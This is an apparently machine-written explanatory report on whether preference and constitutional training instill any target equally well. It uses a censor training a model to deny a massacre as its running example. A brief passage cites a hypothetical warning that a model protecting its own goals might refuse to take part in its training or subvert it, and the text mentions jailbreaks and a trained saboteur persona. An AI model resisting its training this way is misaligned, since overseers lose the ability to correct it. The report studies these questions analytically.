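# Whether preference and constitutional training can instill any behavioral target equally well

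## What would it mean for training to work equally well on any target?

Preference training and constitutional training shape how a large language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. Preference training teaches the model to favor answers that people prefer over answers they reject. In constitutional training, an AI model applies a written set of principles, and its judgements supply the training examples or the reward. Developers mostly use these methods to make models helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with crimes. Nothing obvious stops a government or a company's owner from using them to make a model recite falsehoods, and some critics suppose that the methods work equally well whatever the target. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what "equally well" means.

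### From text predictor to assistant

Models are trained in two phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story about two rivals for the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each rival wants.

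Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers typically take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model's parameters until the Assistant's replies are closer to what they want. Some of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Developers usually add preference and constitutional training as well.

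A model's persona is the consistent character its answers express, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. A person who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same and the situation explains the difference. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that view, the Assistant's values come from fragments of human and fictional character in the pretraining text, so a trainer always builds on what the model has already learned. The view may be incomplete, as its proponents admit. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on stories about human characters, arbitrary quirks also passed to the Assistant,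 such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, a habit that is hard to match to any persona in the pretraining text.

A behavioral target is the conduct, value, belief or character that a trainer wants the model to show. The trained model may not match it. *An Introduction to Character Training*, an RLHF Book lecture on how developers craft a model's personality, explains that a constitution is an input to training and should not be read as a description of how the trained model behaves.

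### Reading a model's internal activity

Two tools let researchers check what training has done inside a model as well as what comes out of it.

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. One can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space that tracks one concept or trait, and the usual way to find one is subtraction. The researchers behind *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) collected altruistic and non-altruistic answers from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer reached at least 50 and its counterpart did not. At each layer $\ell$ they then computed

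$$x^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(P_i^{(\ell)} - N_i^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of pairs they kept, and $P_i$ and $N_i$ are the average activations on the altruistic and non-altruistic answer of pair $i$. Adding a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, tests whether the direction affects behavior or merely accompanies it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same recipe on whole characters. They had three open models play up to 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the mean of the roles from the mean of the models' default behavior. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models readier to lose themselves in other roles. When the team ran the same texts through the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, the main axes of variation between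 characters came out nearly identical, which suggests that post-training finds this structure already in place.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from the activations. In the version that *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) sets out, it has the form

$$P(\text{True} \mid x_\ell) = \sigma(w_\ell^{T} x_\ell + b_\ell),$$

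where $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers usually fit the probe on most of a set of true and false statements and test it on the rest. What makes the tool interesting here is a finding by Burns and colleagues, which *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) recounts: a model can represent a statement's truth internally even while it gives the wrong answer. Probes have limits, though. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found them reliable mainly for recalled facts, and much less so where the model has to compute something on the way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. That is awkward for anyone who wants to probe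 a model trained to deny something, since denials are negated statements.

### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026) give the clearest recent statement of the critics' case in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper that received an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers commonly define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, but Ball and Hackemann observe that this definition does not specify whose. They call the methods "purpose-agnostic tools" and argue that whoever defines the values decides whether the system serves safety or oppression. The technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a historical event. They distinguish censorship, which puts information out of users' reach, from manipulation, which distorts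 facts or slants answers. Since all alignment suppresses or alters some output, they propose a non-technical test for misuse, based on whether the use violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at everyone else's expense.

Suppose two operators (companies or agencies that train and run models) start from copies of the same base model. One trains its copy to refuse help with building weapons, and the other trains its copy to deny a massacre documented in photographs, court records and survivors' testimony, and described many times in the pretraining text. Ball and Hackemann claim that nothing in the toolkit distinguishes the two jobs.

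The two training jobs differ in more than their morality, however. One concerns weapons and the other a massacre, and a refusal withholds information while a denial asserts something false. To separate these differences, the operator who wants the massacre forgotten could do a third training run that teaches the model only to decline to discuss it. If the model learns this as easily as it learns to decline to discuss weapons, but learns the denial poorly, then the difficulty comes from the falsehood and not from the politics.

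The operator hiding the massacre can also choose when to act. Ball and Hackemann describe three stages of control. Developers can filter articles about the massacre out of the pretraining data, use post-training, or intervene at inference time, while the model is running. At inference time, they can use a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or a separate classifier that blocks unwanted output. Ball and Hackemann rate the stages as follows.

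| | Filtering of pretraining data | Post-training | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

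In the last row, Ball and Hackemann grant that post-training's changes to a model's parameters are "more shallow than pre-training modifications", and that further training can remove them and adversarial prompts can get around them. So they do not think that every way of instilling a target works equally well. However, they compare stages of training and never compare different targets at the same stage. Their evidence consists of documented cases, such as Chinese chatbots that decline political questions, which show that people have already used these methods for censorship. The cases don't show whether a censor's targets take more resources to instill or hold less firmly than a safety team's.

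### A weak claim and a strong one

Ball told the news service of her university, LMU, that "the very same methods" that reliably block dangerous content can also block legitimate information (*The other side of AI safety*, 2026). This claim is true on one reading but unproven on another.

The weak form of the claim is that for every target, some amount of data and computing will get the model to show it, at least on the kind of question used in training. The strong form is that, given the same starting model, method and budget, training instills every target equally well. Let $m(t, B)$ be how well training instills target $t$ with budget $B$. The weak form requires only that for each $t$ there is some $B$ at which $m(t, B)$ passes a chosen threshold. The strong form requires that $m(t, B) = m(u, B)$ for any two targets $t$ and $u$ and any budget $B$. "Purpose-agnostic", as Ball and Hackemann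 use it, refers to the weak form. In this report, "content-agnostic" always refers to the strong form.

Suppose a thousand examples are enough to train the weapons refusal, while the denial needs fifty thousand and still fails whenever a user asks in a different language. Both operators would have succeeded on their training questions, so the weak form would hold. The strong form would fail because the denial needed far more examples and was less robust.

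*What's in a Tree?* (2026) pretrained models on one artificial source of sequences and fine-tuned them on another. Some targets were much harder to reach than others, almost entirely because of the target's own statistics. Highly predictable sequences were harder to reach, relative to the best achievable score. At similar predictability, so were sequences in which distant tokens carry information about each other. A formula with four parameters accounted for 82–99% of the variance across 81 pairings of source and target. Artificial sequences are very different from refusals and denials, and the result doesn't show which behaviors are hard to teach. But it does show that the same content-neutral training procedure can work better on some targets than on others.

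Ball and Hackemann's political warning needs only the weak form, because a state that wants a massacre denied will still pay if a modest training bill rises fifty-fold. The strong form matters more to people trying to resist or detect such training. The paper discusses a libertarian argument that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, act as a kind of "freedom insurance", much as private networks help people past internet censorship. How well jailbreaks serve that purpose depends on how firmly the trained denials hold. If the strong form fails, training could work better for the censor's targets than for the safety team's.

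### Five ways in which targets can differ

Measuring how well training works on a target requires first defining "well." Researchers who edit single facts in trained models faced this problem early. *CaseEdit* (2025) lists their four standard tests: whether the edit works on the exact input, whether it carries over to paraphrases, whether it leaves unrelated answers alone, and whether the model can reason from the new fact. *SCAN* (2026) adds a test of general ability, using exams such as MMLU. Neither paper's tests cover how much training the change took or whether it lasts, both of which matter for behavioral targets.

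One way to compare targets is by how much data and computing a trainer needs to reach a given level of each. Ball and Hackemann rightly note that a provider using a constitution can redirect training by rewriting the guidelines, without collecting new preference data. This makes a new instruction easy to issue, whether it concerns weapons or the massacre, but how many examples the model needs to learn it is a separate question.

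Success on trained questions is the share of them on which the model shows the target behavior. Of the five measures, it is the most likely to make targets look alike, because two models can both score 100% even if one only just reached that score.

Training would also have to generalize equally well to untrained questions. A model trained to refuse weapons requests should also refuse when asked about a weapon that no training example mentioned. A model trained to deny the massacre has to generalize much further, because it must also leave the event out of timelines of the decade, the biography of the general who ordered it and explanations of the sanctions that followed. If it denies the event when asked directly but lists it among the general's crimes, it has learned how to answer that question without coming to believe that the massacre never happened.

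The next question is whether a target survives pressure and later training. Pressure includes jailbreaks, a user who quotes the court records, and long conversations that training seldom covered. Even the most ordinary target, the helpful Assistant, doesn't always hold up. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed in character when answering coding and how-to questions, but drifted when users made emotional disclosures or demanded that the model reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their persona. Later training can also undo a target, even when its purpose is unrelated, and researchers have devised tests of how deep a target goes.

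Finally, training can have side effects on a model's other conduct and on its abilities. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret can train it to claim ignorance or to say openly that it cannot share the contents. Both answers keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues expect the untruthful one to make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. If they are right, training a model to deny the massacre would make it less honest in a way that training it to refuse weapons requests would not. Their prediction comes from their model of personas, and they report no experiment comparing the two answers about the system prompt.

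Side effects may also depend on a model's history. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) put some models through preliminary training meant to tie two behaviors together, which left both at or near zero. It then fine-tuned these models, and others without the preliminary training, on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that displayed only one of the behaviors. Both behaviors rose in the models with the preliminary training, while only the trained one rose in the others. The same fine-tuning can therefore have different side effects in two models that looked identical beforehand, so a fair comparison of preference and constitutional training has to start both from the same model.

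## Does anything in the training methods depend on what is taught?

The operator who wants the model to refuse weapons requests and the operator who wants it to deny the massacre could run the same training programs with the same settings. The formulas in those programs have terms for a prompt, an answer, a label and a probability, but not for whether the answer is true or whom it harms. To that extent, Ball and Hackemann are right. The subject matter still affects the numbers that go into the formulas, through the labels or written principles, any AI model that writes or judges the training answers, and the starting model.

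### Learning from example text

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of an example answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each step makes the example's tokens a little likelier. To turn a refusal into a denial, the operator replaces the text of $y$ and leaves the rest alone.

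The loss does depend on how likely the model already was to give the answer. If the starting probability is 0.3, the loss on the whole answer is 1.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the starting probability is one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) applies the same loss to whole documents, much as pretraining does. The trainer picks a claim, has a language model write articles, reports and other texts that take the claim for granted, and trains the target model to predict them. For the massacre, these might include a biography of the general that goes from one posting to the next without mentioning any killing. The documents don't need to include any questions about the event. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, mention earlier work that changed an assistant's apparent beliefs by training it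 on documents implying that AI assistants already held them.

### Learning from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is built on such comparisons. A model, usually one that has already been through SFT, answers each prompt twice, and a person picks the better answer. The trainer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r$, on the assumption that

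$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over the pairs, where $w$ marks the answer that won and $l$ the one that lost. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Finally, the trainer adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

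Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on, and because without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, treats the shift in the model's own probabilities as the reward and minimizes

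$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

over pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Each update makes the preferred answer likelier and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that grows when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At the first step $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so both logarithms are zero and the weight is exactly one half, whether the pair concerns weapons or the massacre.

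### Rewarding the model's own answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, needs neither example answers nor ready-made pairs. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a scoring rule or reward model rates each. The trainer converts each rating $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely.

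In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT, DPO and GRPO to train three open base models on American survey questions where the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They trained on eleven different mixtures of the two groups' answers, keeping the prompts and the number of examples the same. The chosen group's answer was the text to reproduce in SFT, the preferred response in DPO and the rewarded option in GRPO. Switching groups changed only which group's answer was used this way.

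A censor can make the same swap. Ball and Hackemann point out that an operator who controls the process can choose the comparisons and hire and brief sympathetic annotators. They also cite a report that China's cyberspace regulator requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The political and non-political refusals are in the same file and format.

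### Letting a written constitution supply the labels

The original method for constitutional training, from *Constitutional AI* (2022), has two stages. In the first, a model trained only for helpfulness responds to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model then uses the principles to criticize and revise its response, and the trainer uses the revisions for SFT.

In the second stage the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge compares them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the mechanics. The judge receives each pair as a multiple-choice question along with one principle drawn at random. The trainer reads off the log probabilities that the judge gives to options A and B, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and normalizes them into a label:

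$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}} = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B).$$

The formula for the AI judge's preference labels has the same form as the RLHF preference formula, with the judge's log probabilities in place of the rewards. The labels train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. In the 2022 version of constitutional training, people provided the labels for helpfulness, and the AI labeled only harmlessness.

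Some training methods have fewer steps. A trainer can use a judge's score directly as the reward in GRPO. In OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which Ball and Hackemann also discuss, the model learns to reason over a set of written policies before it answers.

Another method, context distillation, gives one model the constitution in its prompt and trains a second model to behave the same way without it. Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease gently. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answered the same prompts without it. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ then trained the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own, using examples that did not include the constitution. A second stage of training used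 SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which the student described its own character or talked to a copy of itself.

### Do AI judges and writers balk at unwelcome targets?

When an AI model supplies the labels or the text, its knowledge and dispositions affect the training signal. Suppose the operator hiding the massacre writes a principle that answers must agree with the official account. A judge model with no information about that account can't tell which answer agrees with it. It will give each answer a probability near 50%, so the two answers will end up with nearly the same reward.

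A judge that knows the subject well may also be unsuitable because it resists the training. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Constitutional AI* (2023) attributes the method's success to training models on their own judgements, which narrows the gap between what they know about ethics and how they behave. But the essay warns that a model already protecting its own goals could refuse to take part, declare its first draft ethical enough, or revise it in a way that kept those goals safe. The argument concerns hypothetical future systems and is not backed by an experiment, but today's safety-trained models might obstruct a censor in a milder way, by declining to write denials or by scoring them low.

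There is little direct evidence that the training methods depend on what is taught. Maiya and colleagues found that giving the teacher a name and describing it as a "new" AI system "reduces friction" when it has to take on a character. They also started the teacher's private reasoning with a sentence committing it to act on the character's traits. Both measures suggest some reluctance, but the remark about friction covers all eleven of their characters, most of them harmless, and they give no figures for it. The teacher still supplied enough subtly wrong answers to train one of the eleven, a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

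Liu and colleagues checked for a subtler bias in GPT-5.4, which wrote data for them. For a version of their experiment in which models reason before answering, they had it write 60 to 120 words of reasoning towards an answer they had already chosen. If it had argued less strongly for one side, that reasoning might have been shorter or more hedged. They compared length and counted words such as "perhaps" and "somewhat", and found no systematic difference between the groups. This is reassuring for ordinary partisan opinions, but the two measures would miss a weak argument stated confidently, and mainstream survey answers are very different from a denial of mass killing.

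Models that write training data can also pass on values that nobody asked for. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had teacher models, which they had trained towards opposite groups, answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets covering common sense, school and professional subjects, and arithmetic. They then trained smaller student models on each set of answers, none of which dealt with the survey questions. In every combination of teacher, question set and student, the students leaned further towards a group when their teacher did. An operator who buys training text from another company's model may therefore get some of that model's outlook.

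A determined operator can get around a model's refusals, for example by starting from a model trained only for helpfulness, as the 2022 recipe did. The operator also needs a judge model that will score responses as instructed. Finding one is a real obstacle for a small group relying on a commercial model but a minor one for a state with its own laboratories.

### What an unlikely answer costs

The starting model affects the outcome through $\pi_0$, and here the mathematics gives an exact answer. Take the objective from RLHF, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and define

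$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the trained model $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This $\pi^*$ is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to one.

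Now divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that show the target and those that don't. Let $p$ be the total starting probability of the answers that show it, and suppose the reward places each of them a margin $m$ above all the others. The odds at the optimum are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{m/\beta},$$

where $q$ is the new total probability. Taking logarithms, and writing $\text{logit}\,p$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$,

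$$m = \beta\,(\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p).$$

Suppose both operators want their target in 95% of answers and set $\beta = 0.1$. The base model already declines 30% of weapons requests, and it denies the massacre once in a million answers. These two base rates are invented for illustration. For base rate $p$ and target rate $q$, the KL divergence is $q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, and the preference formula converts each margin into the share of comparisons that must favor the target.

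| | Weapons refusal | Massacre denial |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.000001 |
| Reward margin needed | 0.38 | 1.68 |
| KL cost | 0.96 nats | 12.9 nats |
| Comparisons that must favor the target | 59% | 84% |

The denial needs a margin more than four times as large. If the censor applied only the margin that was enough for the weapons refusal, the denial would rise from one answer in a million to about one in 23,000. So within the formula, the strong form of the critics' claim is false whenever two targets start from different probabilities. The weak form still holds, because for any starting probability above zero, some finite margin will raise it to 95%. Rafailov and colleagues prove a similar general result that, under mild assumptions, for every reward function that fits the preference formula there is a model whose probabilities express it.

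The logarithm also keeps the handicap modest. A 300,000-fold difference in starting probability raises the required agreement among labelers only from 59% to 84%, which labelers with clear instructions can reach. But the result is sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the margins become 3.8 and 16.8, and the larger one allows only about one dissenting comparison in 19 million. A trainer can choose a small $\beta$, which loosens the constraint, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that doing so generally improved two open models, but only up to a point.

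An unlikely target is even harder to instill when the AI judge prefers it only weakly. Suppose a judge told to favor the official account gives the denial only a 70% chance of being the better answer in each comparison. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a preference model that fits those labels exactly, the denial ends up in under 0.5% of answers. The same 70% labels would raise the weapons refusal above 99.9%.

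A target doesn't need a larger margin just because it is false. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. If a model started out repeating it half the time, a margin of 0.29 would be enough to make it do so 95% of the time, which is less than the weapons refusal needs. Denying the massacre takes a large margin because the pretraining text describes the event many times. The required margin changes when the text does. Ball and Hackemann cite findings that Western models censor themselves when prompted in Simplified Chinese, in which state control has shaped much of the available text. A model's existing values may matter in the same way, and experiments have tested that directly.

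### Answers that never come up

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the end point of training, which reinforcement learning may never reach. GRPO can reward only answers that the model produces. With eight answers per prompt, the chance that at least one is a weapons refusal is 94%, but for the denial, which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any answer, it is about eight in a million. Liu and colleagues' runs on party opinions sampled eight answers per prompt in each of three passes over 2,500 prompts, or 60,000 answers in all. A run of that size would have about a 6% chance of producing the denial even once.

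If the target behavior does appear in the sampled answers, the training signal is strong. When one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. Similarly, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says a model can learn a great deal from a few correct attempts at a hard problem. But if all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, and the model learns nothing about the target from that group. Graded rewards can help if some answers come closer to the target than others, because those answers get partial credit.

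SFT avoids the problem because the trainer supplies the answer. DPO avoids it only when the preferred answers come from a source other than the starting model. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the starting model generates both answers in a pair, so a labeler would hardly ever see a one-in-a-million denial to choose. Maiya and colleagues avoid this by giving the teacher a system prompt. A model that almost never denies the massacre unprompted may do so readily when its system prompt includes that instruction, and distillation then trains the student on those replies with the prompt removed. Critique and revision works in much the same way.

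DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can decrease while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one does so faster. The model might then stop describing the massacre and say something else entirely. Maiya and colleagues added a small SFT term that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred answers.

Liu and colleagues began every training sequence with SFT because the base models couldn't yet answer in the required format. Before training, the models picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions, regardless of its content, so GRPO would have had few other answers to reward. Trainers commonly combine methods for reasons like these.

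### What the derivation leaves out

The optimum $\pi^*$ assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to its answers, but a trained network can't. All its answers depend on the same parameters, training stops after a finite number of steps, and the reward model may score unfamiliar answers inaccurately. Some trainers also drop the KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues did in GRPO by setting its coefficient to zero, and the formula for $\pi^*$ then no longer applies. Without the penalty, the ideal model always gives the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was at the start. The starting model matters only through which answers it samples and how far training gets.

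The derivation's most important limitation is that it treats each prompt separately. It covers how hard it is to train a model to deny the massacre in reply to one question, but not whether the model will then leave the massacre out of a timeline of the decade. That depends on how learning carries over from some questions to others, which Liu and colleagues measured. They held back half of their survey questions from training, then took each model's rate of agreement with a group on those questions and subtracted the group's share of the training answers. If 80% of the training answers were Democratic and the model gave the Democratic answer 90% of the time, the score would be +10 points. A model whose training had no effect on the held-back questions would average −25. The ranges below cover the three base models, with each model's score averaged over five combinations of SFT, DPO and GRPO.

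| Groups compared | Training examples | Score on trained questions | Score on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 2,500 | +11.5 to +12.1 | −5.4 to +0.8 |
| Education | 1,950 | +5.5 to +14.2 | −17.7 to −11.9 |
| Religion | 1,300 | +11.6 to +14.1 | −4.8 to −4.2 |

The models learned all three kinds of opinion on the trained questions, and two of the three models learned each kind about equally well. On the held-back questions, opinions linked to education carried over much less than the others. The amount of training data doesn't explain this difference, since opinions linked to religion had the fewest examples and carried over well. One possible reason is that a party's positions are closely connected in the text models learn from, so a model trained on some can infer the rest, while college graduates' views are less closely connected. Liu and colleagues' results don't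 establish whether this is the reason, but they show that the same three algorithms produced similar results across the kinds of opinion on the trained questions and unequal results on the held-back ones.

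## Do a model's existing values make some targets harder to reach?

Operators seldom train a blank model. The censor who wants the massacre denied may start from a base model, whose outlook comes from its pretraining text, or from an assistant that another company has already trained to answer candidly. In the formula for the optimum, the starting model matters only through the probability it already gives the target answer, which sets the reward margin a trainer needs. If nothing else matters in practice, a target is hard to reach only when its starting probability is low, and two targets with the same starting probability are equally hard whatever they are about. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on opinions and cultural values, which come in opposed pairs, so a trainer can keep the questions the same and swap which side is the target.

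### Teaching either side of a disagreement

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses questions about everyday decisions based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. Each dimension has two opposite poles, such as collectivism and individualism. Every question describes a situation and offers two reasonable actions, one for each pole. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one pole at a time, for a total of twelve SFT runs per model. They held out every question about work and family to test whether the training generalized to new topics.

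Training worked in both directions on all six dimensions, even where the base model had leaned the other way. With SFT, the models chose the trained pole on nearly all held-out questions after seeing a small fraction of the training data. They also argued for it increasingly often in open-ended answers, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

These are all respectable positions, and each run trained only one dimension. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model learns an unusual combination of views, such as strong individualism with strong deference to authority, as easily as a familiar one.

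Liu and colleagues found a similar result for party politics. They ran SFT on eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with training answers that ranged from all Republican to all Democratic. For each model, they counted the questions on which it gave each party's majority answer and divided the Democratic count by the sum of the two. The scores ran from 0.00 to 0.99, so SFT could make the same base model agree almost entirely with either party.

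### When a model's opinions take shape

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through post-training. They assembled 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families answer each question five times at many points during training. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

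Most of the change in the models' stances happened early in SFT. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, nearing its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, raised support for immigration by 15 points and hardly changed neutrality. Neither dataset was designed to teach politics, but about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, and the models took on the slant of their data.

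The researchers then applied three preference methods to the resulting models: DPO; PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model. With two widely used preference datasets, they report minimal change. This slightly understates the effect, since SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most shifts were much smaller. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differed mainly in style and length, so they provided little signal for changing the models' positions.

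Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained once with the supportive responses preferred and once with the opposed responses preferred. On immigration, PPO moved Llama 3 3B by at most two points in either direction, probably because its KL penalty held the model near its starting point. A smaller penalty allowed larger shifts. The model already favored support after SFT, and DPO strongly amplified that support when supportive responses were preferred. When opposed responses were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

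That fits the prediction about distance, but the model started out leaning towards support in both runs, so opposition to immigration might simply be harder to teach. A fair test needs some starting models that lean towards support and some that lean towards opposition.

### Undoing an opinion

The eleven copies of Llama, from firmly Republican to firmly Democratic, are such a set. Liu and colleagues gave each copy another round of training on each of the eleven mixtures and looked for the mixture that brought its agreement score back to 0.5, where it favors neither party. They did the same with Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

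After a second round of SFT, the first made little difference. Every copy crossed the balance point when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. With DPO, training on a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it had been, and an extreme copy returned to balance only when a clear majority of the new answers came from the other party.

The loss functions explain the difference. SFT's loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture in the data, whatever the model did before. DPO's loss depends on how far the model has moved. Suppose a share $s$ of comparisons favors one of two answers, and the model starts out giving that answer with probability $p$. At the optimum the new probability $q$ satisfies

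$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ the last factor is 1, so DPO's optimum on balanced data is the original model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these runs, a model that gives one answer 99% of the time needs about 61% of comparisons to favor the other answer to reach an even split. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but the pattern is the same.

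The formula also explains why training can amplify a preference in the data. If a model starts out evenly split between two parties and 60% of comparisons favor one, the optimum gives that party's answer about 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues found amplification on the trained questions after all five of their training sequences. Part of it comes from their scoring, which counts only a model's most likely answer, so a 60% preference can look like 100%. The effect shrank but remained when they compared full probability distributions. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture in the training data.

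The table shows amplification and the difficulty of removing an opinion. Amplification is averaged across the three models and the three kinds of opinion (party, education and religion). Difficulty of removal is the number of starting copies, out of eleven per model, that no mixture of party answers could bring back to balance.

| Training sequence | Average amplification | Copies never balanced (Llama / Qwen / OLMo) |
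|---|---|---|
| SFT (repeated for removal) | +15.4 points | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | at most 2 each |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | at most 2 each |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | 3 / 7 / 0 |

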